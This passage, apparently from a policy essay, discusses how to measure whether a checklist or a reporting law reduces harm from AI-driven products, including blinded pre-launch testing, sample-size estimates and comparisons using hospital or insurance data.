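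Before launch, independent testers would try to reproduce those failures in every product, without knowing which group the product came from. They would also test for some failures not on the list, to check whether teams had become more careful in general or had only fixed the listed problems.

Suppose 40% of ordinary products fail one of these tests, and the list reduces that to 25%. With about 150 teams in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it measured real injuries instead, and the list halved the share of products that harm someone in a year from 2% to 1%, each group would need about 2,300 teams for the same chance.

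Researchers could use the new laws to study real harm without recruiting anyone, by comparing products that become subject to a reporting duty with similar ones that do not, before and after the duty begins. Chincholikar and Chawla present their figures as a baseline for this kind of comparison, but their study measures what companies tell investors, not how many people get hurt. Counting incident reports would not work either, because a duty to report will increase their number even if products become safer. Researchers would need an independent source, such as hospital records or insurance claims, and would have to divide the harm by how much people use each product. Waymo's published mileage already makes that division possible for driverless taxis, but most companies that sell medical, police or chatbot software publish nothing comparable.
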